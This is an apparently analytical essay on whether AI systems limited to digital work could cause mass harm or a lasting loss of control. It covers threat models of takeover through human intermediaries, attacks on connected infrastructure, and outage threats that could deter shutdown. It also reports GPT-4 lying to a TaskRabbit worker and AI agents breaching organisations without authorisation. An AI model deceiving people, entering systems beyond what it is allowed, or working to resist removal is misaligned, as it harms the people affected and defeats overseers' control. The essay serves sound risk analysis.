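# Whether AI Systems Limited to Digital Work Could Cause a Catastrophe While People Still Do the Physical Labour

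## The question, its terms and the argument it tests

In the best-known argument that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, a single system improves itself so fast that people have no time to react. In another version, AI systems get better year by year, companies and governments hand them more work because it is to their advantage, and the systems pursue aims that differ from those of the people who rely on them. No single moment marks the loss of control in this version, but people eventually find that the important decisions depend on systems they can no longer overrule.

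Much of the work that people hand over to AI in this story happens at a computer, such as writing software, moving money, answering messages and drawing up plans. Other people still lay the cable, bring fuel to the generator and replace the failed server. Would handing over the computer work be enough for a catastrophe, or does the argument also need robots, automated factories and machine control of infrastructure? The answer affects how people should defend against hostile AI. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks the right response is to keep it away from weapons and key infrastructure. That is a strong defence if a catastrophe requires machines that can do physical work, but it leaves a large gap if digital work is enough.

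### How the gradual case runs

Proponents first have to explain why AI capability would keep growing. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales describes two feedback loops that could drive this growth. AI tools help engineers build better AI tools, and profitable AI funds research that makes AI more profitable. The gains Bales has in mind can be as ordinary as human programmers working faster, and neither loop requires a machine to rewrite itself overnight. He also accepts that diminishing returns could slow both loops.

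Price competition pushes firms to delegate work to AI systems. If a system handles insurance claims for less than the staff cost, a firm that refuses to use it loses ground to a firm that does. Power can pass to AI systems this way without anyone intending it. Bales suggests that AI systems could eventually outnumber people, and says they already drive cars, trade stocks, operate military drones and act as personal assistants, at least in prototype. Because his list mixes desk work with the control of machinery, it doesn't show how much danger would remain without the cars and drones.

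The claim about aims is the most contested part. Developers train current systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out their goals line by line, and Bales notes that a goal may emerge from training without any designer choosing it. On this view, giving a system goals that reliably respect human interests is an unsolved technical problem. Proponents add an argument called instrumental convergence, which holds that systems with very different goals would tend to seek money, computing power and freedom from interruption, because these help with almost any goal. For example, a trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, has a reason to gather more capital and avoid being shut down.

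The argument does not require a machine cleverer than any person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that human-like skill would be enough if the systems sought to disempower humanity and their population roughly matched or exceeded the human one. Proponents sometimes illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a hostile population of skilled people, as large as our own, lives on another planet and can reach Earth only through the internet. They think we would be right to worry about these people, even though none of them could do physical work here.

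Many people reject the claim about aims. Bales quotes the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", and contrasts him with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and take the threat seriously. Bales himself guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk, but he assumes they will in order to ask what would follow. The dispute about robots needs the same assumption, because if AI systems never act against people's interests, it hardly matters whether they can do physical work.

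### Digital-only delegation and physical control

Digital-only delegation means that AI systems decide and act through computers, in software, finance, communications and planning, while people do the physical work. Physical control means that AI systems move matter themselves by operating robots, vehicles, factories or plant. The difference is whether a person physically acts between the system's output and the movement that results, though some ordinary arrangements are hard to classify this way.

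Suppose an AI system schedules maintenance at a power plant, deciding who inspects which pump and when, while people do all the physical work. By the test, this is digital-only delegation, but the plant's condition still depends on the schedule. If the system keeps putting off the inspection of a worn bearing, the bearing eventually fails, even though no worker has done anything wrong. An experienced fitter may notice the gap and raise it, but a contractor who sees only this week's jobs probably won't. Harm by omission is a problem for anyone who counts on workers to refuse harmful orders, because no one orders them to do anything harmful.

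An AI system that can send commands to a circuit breaker, the switch that cuts or restores current on a power line, has physical control even though it has no robot and only sends data. When it sends the command to open, a mechanism parts the contacts and the current stops, without a person acting in between. The breaker is a connected machine, meaning existing equipment that takes commands from a computer. Control of this sort is narrow because the system can make only the moves that engineers built into the device. It can open and close the breaker but can't clean it, mend it or build a replacement. Still, a company can move from digital-only delegation to physical control by granting a login, without buying new machines, and its managers may go on thinking of the arrangement as software. The American research organisation RAND makes a related point about robots, warning policymakers that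 millions of them could be "a software update away" from giving hostile AI a body.

A warehouse is harder to classify. An AI system tells each picker which shelf to go to, what to take and which box to put it in. People do all the moving, so the test classes the warehouse as digital-only delegation. One reader, commenting on a sceptical essay of Lee's, argued that relying on people for the physical work makes less difference than it seems to. The reader wrote that a rogue AI in the software of a large fulfilment centre could send any product to any address without the workers knowing, then use faked phone calls to persuade gullible recipients to assemble and release drones. The same reader imagined an AI in a mapping company's data centre sending human drivers wherever it liked. Another participant thought these were good examples but had trouble seeing how traffic jams and consumer drones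 would lead to taking over the world.

Unlike robots, the pickers could stop, which matters a great deal to the sceptic. But they have no reason to stop, since the orders look like yesterday's. So the definitions are right to draw the line at whether human hands do the physical work. What the person knows is a separate question. A human intermediary is a person who does physical or official acts that serve an AI system's aims, knowingly or not, and much of the dispute depends on how such people would behave.

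### Mass harm, lasting loss of control, extinction

"Catastrophe" covers three very different outcomes. Mass harm means death or destruction on a very large scale, from which humanity can recover. A lasting loss of control means people can no longer correct or remove the AI systems that shape their future, whether or not many people die. Extinction means no humans are left.

A system that causes mass harm need not survive it. A long blackout could kill a great many people even if it also stopped the data centres. A lasting loss of control requires no deaths or damage, but the systems must keep running and people must keep failing to switch them off. People might still do all the maintenance.

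Extinction is the catastrophe that would require the most of an AI. The Sociable, a technology news site, summarised a RAND study that examined several routes to it. To cause extinction through a pandemic, an AI would have to make and release pathogens, then reach isolated groups and kill the survivors. Malicious geoengineering would require it to mass-manufacture gases with an extreme warming effect. On any route, the AI would need the objective of causing extinction, access to key cyber-physical systems (machinery under computer control), the ability to operate without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade people. The second and third requirements concern the physical world directly. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, called pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom.

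However, extinction need not come quickly. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had already taken control would have billions of years to carry out any plan. Bales draws a more modest link between loss of control and extinction. People who care whether humanity survives currently make many of the decisions that affect its survival, and a loss of control would remove that safeguard even if no person or AI aimed at extinction.

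People who argue about AI risk often have different outcomes in mind without noticing. In the discussion under Lee's essay, one participant accepted that AI might affect politics in unpredictable ways but called that a very different claim from literal extinction. Another replied that an AI which pushed the world closer to nuclear war as a side effect would be "plenty bad enough". Both remarks are fair, and a digital-only system might be able to make nuclear war more likely without having any means of causing extinction.

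### Power over people and power to do things

Loss of control is the vaguest of the three outcomes, and Bales's work on power helps to make it precise. He starts by distinguishing two senses of power. One person has power over another to the extent that they can get that person to do things he or she would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions, whoever else is involved.

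Power over someone does not always harm them. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. He calls power over someone domination when it is illegitimate. Someone always loses from domination, but people can gain power to do things without anyone losing. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may get rich and be able to do more, and the patients can do more too.

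Instrumental convergence is a claim about power to do things, while the rule that one party's gain in power is another's loss holds only for domination. It therefore doesn't follow that people will lose power just because AI systems gain it. To reach that conclusion, a proponent has to show either that the systems would go on to dominate people or that, in gathering and using resources, they would take away what people need.

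Bales then distinguishes two kinds of loss. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A lasting loss of control is a kind of disenfranchisement in which people permanently lose the ability to correct or remove the AI systems. People could lose that ability and keep nearly everything else. In one of Bales's scenarios, humanity runs a flourishing society on Earth while AI systems govern the rest of the galaxy. He counts that humanity as largely disenfranchised, though he admits that some would dispute the word. On a smaller scale, AI-run companies might pay their human staff well while nobody could any longer change what the companies were for. Bales notes that such employment could even improve people's lives.

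For an AI system without robots, power over people and power to do things overlap, because apart from using connected machines, it can act in the physical world only through people. Bales observes that control of human labour can itself be a form of power to do things. He also thinks that AI systems would have a motive to control people only within a certain range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. Weaker systems couldn't get power over people, and much stronger ones would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger. He leaves open whether the zone exists, because any system able to overpower people might also be able to do without them. In a footnote, though, he allows for a system that is strong in the respects that let it seize power but weak in others, so that it still benefits from human labour. A system that plans better than any government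 ministry but can't do physical work fits that description well, so the zone may be most plausible under digital-only delegation.

Two of Bales's qualifications favour the sceptic. First, an AI system that needs human labour may do better to pay for it than to force it, since force invites retaliation, and people who retaliate would have other AI systems to help them. Economic pressure and manipulation might still give the system power over people, but Bales thinks the argument then becomes more complicated and needs further steps. Second, disenfranchisement is much more plausible if some systems have large-scale, long-term goals, because systems with modest, short-term goals have little reason to steer civilisation. He adds that many systems with modest goals might together disempower people without any of them aiming to, but he sets that possibility aside as needing its own paper, though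 the gradual case depends on it most.

### The sceptic's argument

Lee makes the sceptical case in unusually concrete terms. In his essay he wrote that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. In the discussion below the essay, he considered Karnofsky's suggestion that AI systems could develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He imagined an AI attempting this with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers. He argued that a large factory would need a permit almost anywhere in the developed world, and that the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. Recruits with the right skills would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. A remote island would need ports and airports before anyone could start on a factory,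 and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops scattered around the world could produce a lot of small arms, but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires.

Lee's target there is a rapid takeover by force. Stated more generally, so that it also applies to a gradual loss of control, the sceptic's argument has four premises:

1. Without robots, an AI system's physical harm must pass through people.
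2. Enough of those people would notice or refuse.
3. AI systems need people to keep running, so they cannot defeat or discard them.
4. AI systems cannot move from digital to physical control while people object.

The conclusion is that digital-only delegation does not suffice for a catastrophe.

In premise 2, how many refusals are "enough" depends on the plan. A few informers among the thousands of workers in Lee's robot factory could stop that plan, while a plan that needs one laboratory technician fails only if that technician refuses. Premise 3 also requires a distinction between "defeat" and "discard". A system that needs human labour clearly can't discard all the people who supply it, but it is less clear that it can't rule them.

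Each of the main replies to the sceptic denies a different part of this argument. People who worry about connected machines deny premise 1. Software can open a connected circuit breaker without anyone's agreement, and an attack on payment systems could leave people without food or fuel even though the software moved nothing itself. If this reply is right, software could cause mass harm without robots or recruits, but the requirements for causing extinction would stay roughly the same.

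Most replies dispute premise 2. A reader of Lee's essay pointed out that anyone can already earn money from remote work and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit, and asked what would happen if an AI broke into someone's email and blackmailed them. The warehouse example also counts against premise 2, because the pickers would see nothing unusual. Another reader cited Pizzagate (a conspiracy theory that led a man to fire a gun in a Washington restaurant) and the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021 as proof that people will act on false beliefs in the real world. One objection was that such movements consist mostly of true believers who draw one another in, and that software might struggle to start one from nothing.

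There are two replies to premise 3. The first accepts that AI systems depend on people but disputes how long they will do so, and on how many people. Its main proponent is Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she defines self-sufficient AI as an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, her debate with Lee, she says that full extinction seems to require self-sufficiency, which is a point in the sceptic's favour. But she adds that once AI systems need only thousands of people, or hundreds, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern. The second reply draws on Bales's Goldilocks zone and accepts the dependence entirely. If needing people's labour gives AI systems a motive to control people, then dependence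 protects people from extinction but not from a loss of control.

Lee concedes part of this point. He told Cotra that an AI model could, in theory, make all of a society's high-level decisions, with people using cameras and earpieces to do exactly as it told them, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. He doesn't think people would put up with this, and hopes they wouldn't. So he and Cotra are closer on the technical question than their reputations suggest, and his scepticism about this scenario rests on premise 2.

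The reply to premise 4 is that people may not object, or not in time. Companies buy robots and connect machinery because it is profitable, and a system that already had lasting control of the digital side could wait while they did so, as Existential Risk Observatory's remark about there being no hurry suggests. Lee accepts part of this reply. He finds it totally plausible that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and admits that they may lack the foresight and discipline to avoid doing so. One of his readers thought that this discipline would mean giving up much of what AI and robotics could add to the economy, because people would have to keep doing the physical work.

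## Harm done directly through software, payments and connected machines

The sceptic's first premise, that an AI system without robots can do physical harm only through people, is false if taken literally. In December 2015 hackers cut off the electricity of nearly 225,000 consumers in western Ukraine, as CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* records, without help from anyone at the substations. People planned that attack, but an AI system could in principle send the same commands. The larger argument depends on how much harm software can do this way and how long the harm lasts.

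Software can cause physical harm in two ways without anyone being recruited to help. It can send commands to connected machines, or the software or payment systems that people use to supply food, medicine and power can fail. In the second case, a lorry may stay in its depot because nobody can see what to load, or a pharmacist may turn a patient away because the insurer's system is down, even though no machine has done anything dangerous.

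Rid (2013) pointed out in *More Attacks, Less Violence* that computer code cannot injure a body directly. It can only make a machine do something, and any destruction has to come from energy that the machine already holds or produces. An attacker who controls a pump can use the water pressure, and one who controls a breaker can use the current in the line. The worst that software can do therefore depends heavily on what people have built and connected, and this limit rises as companies put more equipment online.

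### Power and water

The attackers in Ukraine broke into three regional electricity companies. At one of them, 30 substations went offline for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by SANS, a security training company, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. Staff restored the supply by working the substations by hand and switching the control centre from automatic to manual mode. The companies continued to operate under constraints after power returned. The American government blames Russian state hackers, according to an update to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

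A year later, part of Kyiv lost power from 11:53 p.m. on 17 December 2016 until 1:05 a.m., according to C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017). The attack software was also meant to hamper the recovery, as Slowik (2018) explained in a conference talk. Yet the utility switched to manual operation and began restoring power within half an hour.

The most serious recent attacks on water systems came in July 2026. On 26 and 27 July, someone attacked more than 30 water and wastewater facilities in Minnesota at once. Some towns asked residents to use less water because they had little in storage, and others switched to manual operation when equipment malfunctioned, according to National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026). One treatment plant stopped for a few hours. Utilities in at least seven states soon reported incidents to the FBI, and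 Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists lost pressure and flooding among the effects. Untreated groundwater can seep into pipes that lose pressure, and some utilities told customers to boil their water, as Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. The effects were minor in Alpena Township, Michigan, which lost its remote monitoring but kept water and sewer service running throughout, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026).

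In the same month, a suspected Iranian attack shut down a small British power plant for four days. That was far longer than either Ukrainian blackout, but Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports no noticeable effect on the national supply. Consumers kept their power because the plant was small and the rest of the grid was still running, not because of hand repair. That protection would disappear if many plants failed together. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, the journalist Sabin (2026) ties that summer's wave of attacks on utilities to AI.

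### Software and payments that stop

In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to at least 65 countries. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers, and its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later told the World Economic Forum that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Meanwhile, they handled most of the usual volume of cargo by hand. They could do this because the cranes, ships and experienced workers were still there.

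In July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on computers in airlines, banks and hospitals, accidentally sent out a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many of the crashed machines couldn't start up to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Some airlines took days to recover. Estimates of the loss range from $1 billion to $5.4 billion.

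Payment failures have caused less visible harm. In February 2024 a ransomware attack (which locks data and demands money for its return) disabled Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for American pharmacies and hospitals. Many pharmacists couldn't confirm what a patient's insurance would cover, so some patients had to pay the full price or wait for their medicine. In October 2026 a suspected attack on CUSI, which supplies billing software to utilities, disrupted payments in Texas, Illinois, California and Colorado. Customers paid with cash or cheques instead (Topping, 2026, *Suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupts utility bill payments*). This is the mildest case here and perhaps the most instructive, because customers could fall back on older ways of paying that they hadn't yet given up.

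Financial markets limit damage in a different way, by pausing trading and cancelling trades. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly a tenth from its opening level and recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. American market regulators reported that September that one large automated sale of share-index futures set off the fall, and that high-speed trading programs made it worse by passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. An automatic five-second halt in the futures market gave buyers time to return, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

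The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025) that firms relying on similar models could take similar positions and then all sell at once under stress. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. Nobody had observed this behaviour in a market, and the committee presented it as a risk to watch. To cause physical harm, a crash in share prices would have to last long enough to stop wages, trade credit or fuel deliveries, and central banks have had a lot of practice at lending money to prevent that.

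### The case that such harm stays small

*Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (Rid, 2013) gives the best-known version of the sceptical view. Rid took war to require violence, or at least the potential for it, as a means to a political end, and found that almost no cyber attack qualified. His most striking evidence was that no attack carried out through code had yet killed or injured anyone. *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (Stone, 2013) replied that force, violence and lethality are different things, so an attack that hurts no one may still be an act of war. Whether an attack counts as war matters much less for the question of catastrophe than how many people it kills.

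The number of deaths from cyberattacks is no longer zero if one counts indirect causes. In June 2025 King's College Hospital in London said that a 2024 ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death by delaying a test result. But a handful of deaths over decades is very few for a danger that governments have warned about for most of that time.

In *Rewriting History* (2026), Tom Johansmeyer, a University of Kent researcher who spent years in the insurance industry, collected loss estimates for 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998. He counted events that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Fourteen of the 24 happened by 2004, and no event since 2009 has reached the average loss. In an earlier count, he put the total for the whole period at $326.4 billion, about what natural disasters cost in 2024 alone.

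He admits that the data behind these figures are poor. Many of the estimates come from popular lists of the worst viruses, and he calls his figure for one event "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". He thinks the sources are more likely to exaggerate than to understate, which would strengthen his conclusion. But financial losses are a weak guide to deaths, and a study of past catastrophes can't rule out a new kind.

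*Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) attributes the small losses from cyber attacks to reversibility, the relative ease and speed with which people can undo the damage. A hurricane breaks poles, lines and transformers at tens of thousands of points, and crews may have to clear debris before they can reach them. A cyber attack usually leaves the equipment intact. Hurricane Ida cut power to more than a million households in Louisiana for over a week in 2021, while the 2015 cyber attack on Ukraine blacked out 230,000 people for between one and six hours.

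The war in Ukraine allows a more direct comparison of software and explosives, and it gives sceptics a strong argument. In April 2022 Russian hackers tried and failed to cut power to up to two million people with software designed to slow repairs. That November, missiles and bombs cut power to 4.5 million. A state at war, with years of practice attacking the same grid, caused a larger blackout with explosives than with software, and an AI system without physical control would have no explosives.

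A power outage would probably have to last many weeks to cause mass harm. Johansmeyer attributes more than 80 deaths to Hurricane Ida, from causes that include heat exhaustion. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which a cyber attack leaves 93 million Americans without electricity. If the blackout after Ida had caused all of those deaths, which it certainly didn't, and people died at the same rate in the Lloyd's scenario, roughly 3,000 would die. That would be terrible, but not mass harm in the sense used here. The estimate doesn't hold for an outage of many weeks, because hospitals would run out of generator fuel and towns would run out of clean water, and deaths would then rise much faster than the number of days. The danger therefore depends mostly on whether people can still carry out repairs.

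### What AI systems can do on a test network

Rid also argued, in the sceptic's favour, that damaging machinery through software takes rarer and more specialised skill than disrupting an office network. AI could make that skill less rare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures models' hacking skill by setting them loose in simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026.

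The other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", is closer to the question of physical harm because it imitates an industrial control system. The April version of the model failed there, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test showed little about what it could do with the industrial part. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* notes that no other model had passed Cooling Tower.

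These results are impressive, but a real attack would be harder than the tests. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start. The networks are small and undefended, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The simulation also has no operator who might notice something odd and switch the plant to manual control, which is how people ended both Ukrainian blackouts. AISI says its evidence does not show how these skills would carry over to defended systems in the real world. But the models are improving quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it tested beat that trend. Developers have released stronger models since May, so the scores are probably a lower bound on what current models can do.

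In 2026, AI companies' own agents also entered real systems without authorisation. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Nearly all the attackers in Johansmeyer's record were outsiders who had to get past defences. If organisations delegate widely to AI systems, the ability to break in may matter less. An AI system that schedules a utility's maintenance or manages its control software would already have a login, and its commands would look routine. The historical record is a good guide to what hostile outsiders have managed, but it contains almost nothing about a trusted insider that works at thousands of companies at once.

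### Many failures at once, and fewer people who can work by hand

The proponent's best reply to Johansmeyer is that his history is right but the conditions behind it will not last. People in Ukraine, at Maersk and in Minnesota were able to undo the damage by hand because they knew how to run things without the software, and because most of the surrounding economy was still working and could help. Delegating work widely to AI might weaken both conditions.

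Utilities, shippers and banks that buy AI from the same few suppliers will share the same flaws, so a bad update or a harmful goal could affect all of them on the same day. On a smaller scale, one faulty file from CrowdStrike stopped machines on every continent. Eling warns in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* that extreme events of this sort could set off a chain reaction across the economy. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) worry that failures of advanced AI could disrupt many essential services as companies build it into their infrastructure. They add that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

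Johansmeyer expects recovery from a cyber blackout to resemble recovery from a hurricane, in which regions that escaped the storm send crews and supplies. That help would be unavailable if every region lost power at once, because none could spare crews. Repair also relies on software for locating faults, ordering parts and directing crews. To prolong an outage, an AI system could interfere with those tools while causing it, and could time the outage for a heatwave.

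The second worry is that people will lose the ability to step in. In teaching material on the Ukrainian attacks, OT Security Notes (2026) credits the quick recovery to staff who could operate the equipment by hand, and suggests that fully automated systems without a manual override may suffer longer outages. A water company, for example, might replace its round-the-clock operators with an AI system and two engineers on call. The valves would still have hand-wheels, but after ten years hardly anyone would have turned them in an emergency, and two people couldn't be at forty sites. Because nothing goes wrong in an ordinary year, spare staff would look like waste each time the company set its annual budget.

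No city has yet lost the software that ran an essential service and found that nobody could run it by hand, so the evidence that people are losing this ability is mostly reasoning by analogy. Companies also have a reason to keep some manual capacity, because pumps and networks fail even without attacks. Regulators could require staff to practise manual operation, and AI can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. More than 30 facilities failed together in the July attacks, which shows that one attacker can hit many small operators on the same weekend. But the operators switched to manual control, and the worst effects passed quickly.

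Johansmeyer attributes the decline in losses partly to better defences, and says that existing protections have largely held but must keep adapting. He also recommends spending more on recovery and less on trying to prevent every attack. On that reading, past losses were small partly because people kept working to limit them, and a society that had delegated everything to AI, including its fallback, would no longer be doing that work.

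### Which outcomes this route could reach

This route alone does not seem capable of causing extinction. A long collapse of power and payments would still leave survivors, including many people who already live without a reliable grid, and software that can only misuse existing machines could not find them. RAND's requirements for extinction included the ability to operate without human maintainers. An AI system that wrecked the grid would cut off its own electricity while still needing people to restore it.

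Mass harm is possible, though nothing on record comes close to it. It would need either an outage that covers most of a large country, lasts many weeks and defeats repair, or commands to industrial facilities that store dangerous amounts of energy or chemicals. Neither requires robots. The long outage seems unlikely while people can take over by hand as well as they can today, because they have always restored service within days, and usually within hours. It becomes more plausible as companies give more of the work to the same few AI systems and train fewer people to do without them. Premise 1 therefore fails as a general rule, but the sceptic can keep a weaker version, that harm without recruits stays limited as long as people can take over by hand.

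A lasting loss of control is harder to bring about through outages, because an outage gives people a strong reason to disconnect whatever caused it. The threat of an outage might work better. If removing an AI system would stop a country's payments and pumps for a month, ministers might put off removing it year after year, without the system ever having to cause any damage. Its hold would then depend on whether people could cope with the disruption of switching it off, and on what it could persuade or pay them to do in the meantime.

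## People who carry out an AI's instructions

The sceptic's second premise is that when an AI system has to work through people, enough of them would notice a harmful plan or refuse to take part. People have little reason to refuse an order that looks harmless, so they would usually have to notice the plan first. How much they notice depends on how they came to be doing the work. A shop assistant with a list of jobs for the day sees far less of a plan than someone who has agreed to help with it.

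### Amodei's answer to the missing body

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes the kind of AI system that worries him. It is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and millions of copies run at once. It has no body, but it can do whatever a person working remotely can do, including giving directions to people, ordering materials and directing experiments. He asks the reader to imagine a new country of 50 million such geniuses. If they chose to take over the world, he thinks they would have a fairly good chance of succeeding.

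Amodei calls AI systems' lack of a body the best possible counterargument. He answers that they could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, and could speed up work on robots or build a fleet of them. These are forms of physical control, so they don't support the claim that delegating physical work to people is enough. But he also doubts that control requires a physical presence, because people already do much on behalf of others they have never met. In a footnote he adds that AI systems could manipulate large numbers of people, "or simply pay" them, to act in the physical world.

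Amodei is right that strangers do things for one another all the time. But a human manager can give orders remotely partly because they have a company behind them, with a bank account, an address and directors whom the police can find. An AI system could rely on such a company if people had set one up for it, and would otherwise have to fake one. Amodei doesn't discuss how it would fake a company, or how many people would see through it. He worries that training is unpredictable enough for something to go badly wrong, but he doesn't think that AI systems are bound to seek power.

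A person who carries out an AI system's instructions might be an employee following the normal chain of command, a contractor paid for one job, someone the system has deceived, someone it has coerced, or a willing ally. Employees, contractors and deceived people are usually unwitting, while coerced people and allies know at least part of what is going on.

### Employees

An employee can carry out an order that comes through the usual channel without knowing the reason for it. Software already gives many of these orders. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* defines "algorithmic management" as software, with or without AI, that takes over some or all of a human manager's tasks. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers for the OECD. In the United States, 90% of managers said that their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79%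 in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools in the survey, while European firms mostly had between three and five.

These figures overstate how far the handover has gone. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, notes that most current tools assist human managers rather than replace them. Its comparison of surveys also shows that the numbers depend heavily on the question asked. In one 2024 survey, algorithmic management affected 42.3% of workers in the EU, but in another only 14.5% of firms used it.

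Even so, a worker who gets an odd instruction from such a tool may struggle to find out who is responsible for it. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers worried about unclear accountability and 27% about tools whose output they couldn't explain. TUAC (2025), which represents trade unions at the OECD, notes that the same survey found that 55% of American firms monitor their workers' conversations. An AI system with access to those records could learn which workers had become suspicious before they told anyone outside the firm.

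The clearest examples of an AI as employer come from Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses to test what they can do. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to run the business. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people (Blooloop, *Andon Market*). SFist (2026) reports that Luna didn't tell them up front in the interviews that their only boss would be an AI. Another agent, Mona, manages Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that Mona advertised for a barista, read the applications, held the interviews and made the offers. The café has passed an inspection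 by the Swedish labour authorities.

Staff have noticed many of their AI managers' mistakes. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the baristas began to display the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that one of Luna's employees complained that she had to "boss the boss" because the agent forgot things. Anyone in the shop can see these mistakes, but staff would see nothing wrong with an instruction that makes sense on the spot and does its harm somewhere else.

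People also oversee these agents. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes the businesses as having no human decision-makers, which is an exaggeration. The company employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, and its team still approves significant purchases, according to Moneywise. In August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so Andon Labs had to tell it to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. These experiments are good evidence that people will take a job and daily instructions from an AI when a human company guarantees their wages. They are much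 weaker evidence about an agent with aims of its own, since Andon Labs' researchers read the agent's messages to the staff.

Employees of firms with AI managers are the largest group of potential intermediaries. When a firm adopts an AI manager, its whole workforce comes under the AI's direction at once, and no worker has to agree to anything new. The people most likely to expose a harmful plan are the few who can compare different workers' orders, such as supervisors, auditors and owners. AI management is also likely to remove such posts. Petersson expects chief operating officers to have few colleagues in future. If he is right, a firm might keep all its pickers and drivers but lose nearly everyone who could see what they were doing collectively.

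### Paid contractors

A contractor can know even less than an employee about what the work is for, because the job ends before they need to ask. Luna, for example, hired a muralist to decorate the shop, and a muralist has no reason to ask why a client wants a wall painted.

Contractors sometimes question who is hiring them. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers had the model hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked, apparently half-joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers set up the task and helped the model with it, so the test is better evidence of how little a contractor checks than of what the model could do alone. AI agents can now also book people for errands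 through RentAHuman, a dedicated website that opened in February 2026, but the number of people registered there is a poor guide to how much work the agents pay for.

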